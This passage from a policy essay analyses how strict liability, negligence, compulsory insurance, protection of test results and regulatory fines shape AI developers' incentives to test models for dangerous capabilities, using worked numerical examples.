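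Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits over such devices. New products became less common in the affected categories but not in others, and the companies did not slow their patenting. The lawsuits also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. How likely people were to sue depended substantially on public information about adverse events, which is consistent with Ben-Shahar's account of recalls.

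Together, the two studies suggest that holding a company liable can improve safety if the company controls the design, but can drive useful products off the market if it does not. Neither measured how hard companies searched for unknown dangers, so they support the economic models only indirectly.

### Developers that cannot pay

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Suppose it can pay at most 150. Without the test, it faces a 10% chance of losing 150, an expected cost of 15. With the test, it spends 24 on testing and fixing and still has a 2% chance of losing 150, for an expected total of 27. The developer, which economists would call judgment-proof, therefore does not test, and victims bear an expected 85 of harm.

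Strict liability would make the test worthwhile for this developer only if it could pay at least 300. Under negligence with a duty to test, 240 would be enough, because a developer that tests pays nothing for harm the test misses.

The largest developers can easily afford a $20 million test, but the possibility of insolvency weakens their incentive to take more expensive precautions. Suppose a new model carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a delay for further testing would cost $1 billion and prevent the catastrophe four times out of five. The delay would save society an expected $8 billion. A developer with $50 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so the delay would save it an expected $400 million, less than the delay costs, and it would release the model without waiting.

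Insurance can cover part of this gap, but probably not the largest losses. Anthropic's warning about uninsurable catastrophes, which Irreplaceable Education Fund cites, comes from an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026. Companies describe risks broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of likely losses. But it is consistent with Weil's figure of about $10 billion for the usual policy limit.

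Insurers have been cautious about smaller AI losses too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could require every developer of a powerful model to carry liability insurance. If the judgment-proof developer had to buy cover for the full 1,000, a fair premium would be 100 without the test and 20 with it. Its total costs would again be 100 without the test and 44 with it, so it would test. Even 500 of cover would make testing worthwhile, since total costs would be 50 without the test and 34 with it, but the insurance would pay only half of the victims' losses.

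This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has tested. If everyone pays the same premium, the test just adds 24 to the developer's costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also point out that a cautious company may prefer to stay ignorant and fully insured, because an investigation might reveal that it needs expensive precautions. They show that an insurer can solve this problem with a policy that includes a rebate for companies that investigate and take the extra care required. The problem does not arise in the worked example, where even a developer that pays for both the test and the fix spends 70, less than the premium of 100 it would pay without testing.

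Insurers might also pay for better tests. An insurer that covered five similar developers would initially gain from the savings on all five, although competition would gradually force it to pass those savings on to its customers.

The main drawback is that insurers would decide who could release a model. They might refuse to cover small companies, or developers that publish their models' weights and so cannot withdraw a faulty model. For catastrophes too large for insurers to cover, lawmakers would need something else, such as the shared fund in the Price-Anderson Act or the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses.

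### Protecting test results

Another remedy is to stop claimants from using a developer's test results against it. American aviation has a limited version of this. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional rule violations to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Complete secrecy for AI test results would be a mistake. A developer liable only for known dangers could find a dangerous capability, leave it unfixed and save 50, because no victim could prove that it had known. Lawmakers should therefore protect only results that the developer reports to a regulator and acts on within a reasonable time. Even then, some victims would lose evidence they needed to prove carelessness. They would lose much less under strict liability, where they would not have to prove what the developer knew, so the protection fits better with strict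 liability than with negligence. Unlike under a safe harbour, the developer could still have to pay for the harm.

Ben-Shahar proposes limiting manufacturers' liability, partly by changing the rules of evidence, so that recalling a product does not cost them so much more than staying silent. This would help future users at the expense of people already harmed. The limit is easiest to justify when withdrawing a product quickly would prevent many more injuries.

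### Penalties for not testing

A regulator can also fine a developer that skips a required test. In the worked example, if developers are liable only for known dangers, the expected fine has to exceed $24 million to deter them from skipping it. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine itself has to exceed $240 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low on its own. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for a company with annual turnover above $8 billion.

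Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* lists four considerations in choosing between fines of this kind and lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and many victims will not know which model harmed them. Both problems favour regulation.

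A developer that risks only the fine will choose the cheapest test that satisfies the regulator. Suppose a test that costs 2 and finds the capability only 10% of the time is enough. With no liability for missed harm, the developer would choose this test over the better one, because its expected costs would be 2.5 instead of 24. If the developer were also strictly liable, it would choose the better test, because its expected costs would be 44 instead of 92.5. But a strictly liable developer that could pay only 150 in damages would still choose the cheaper test, at an expected cost of 16 instead of 27, unless it had to carry insurance.
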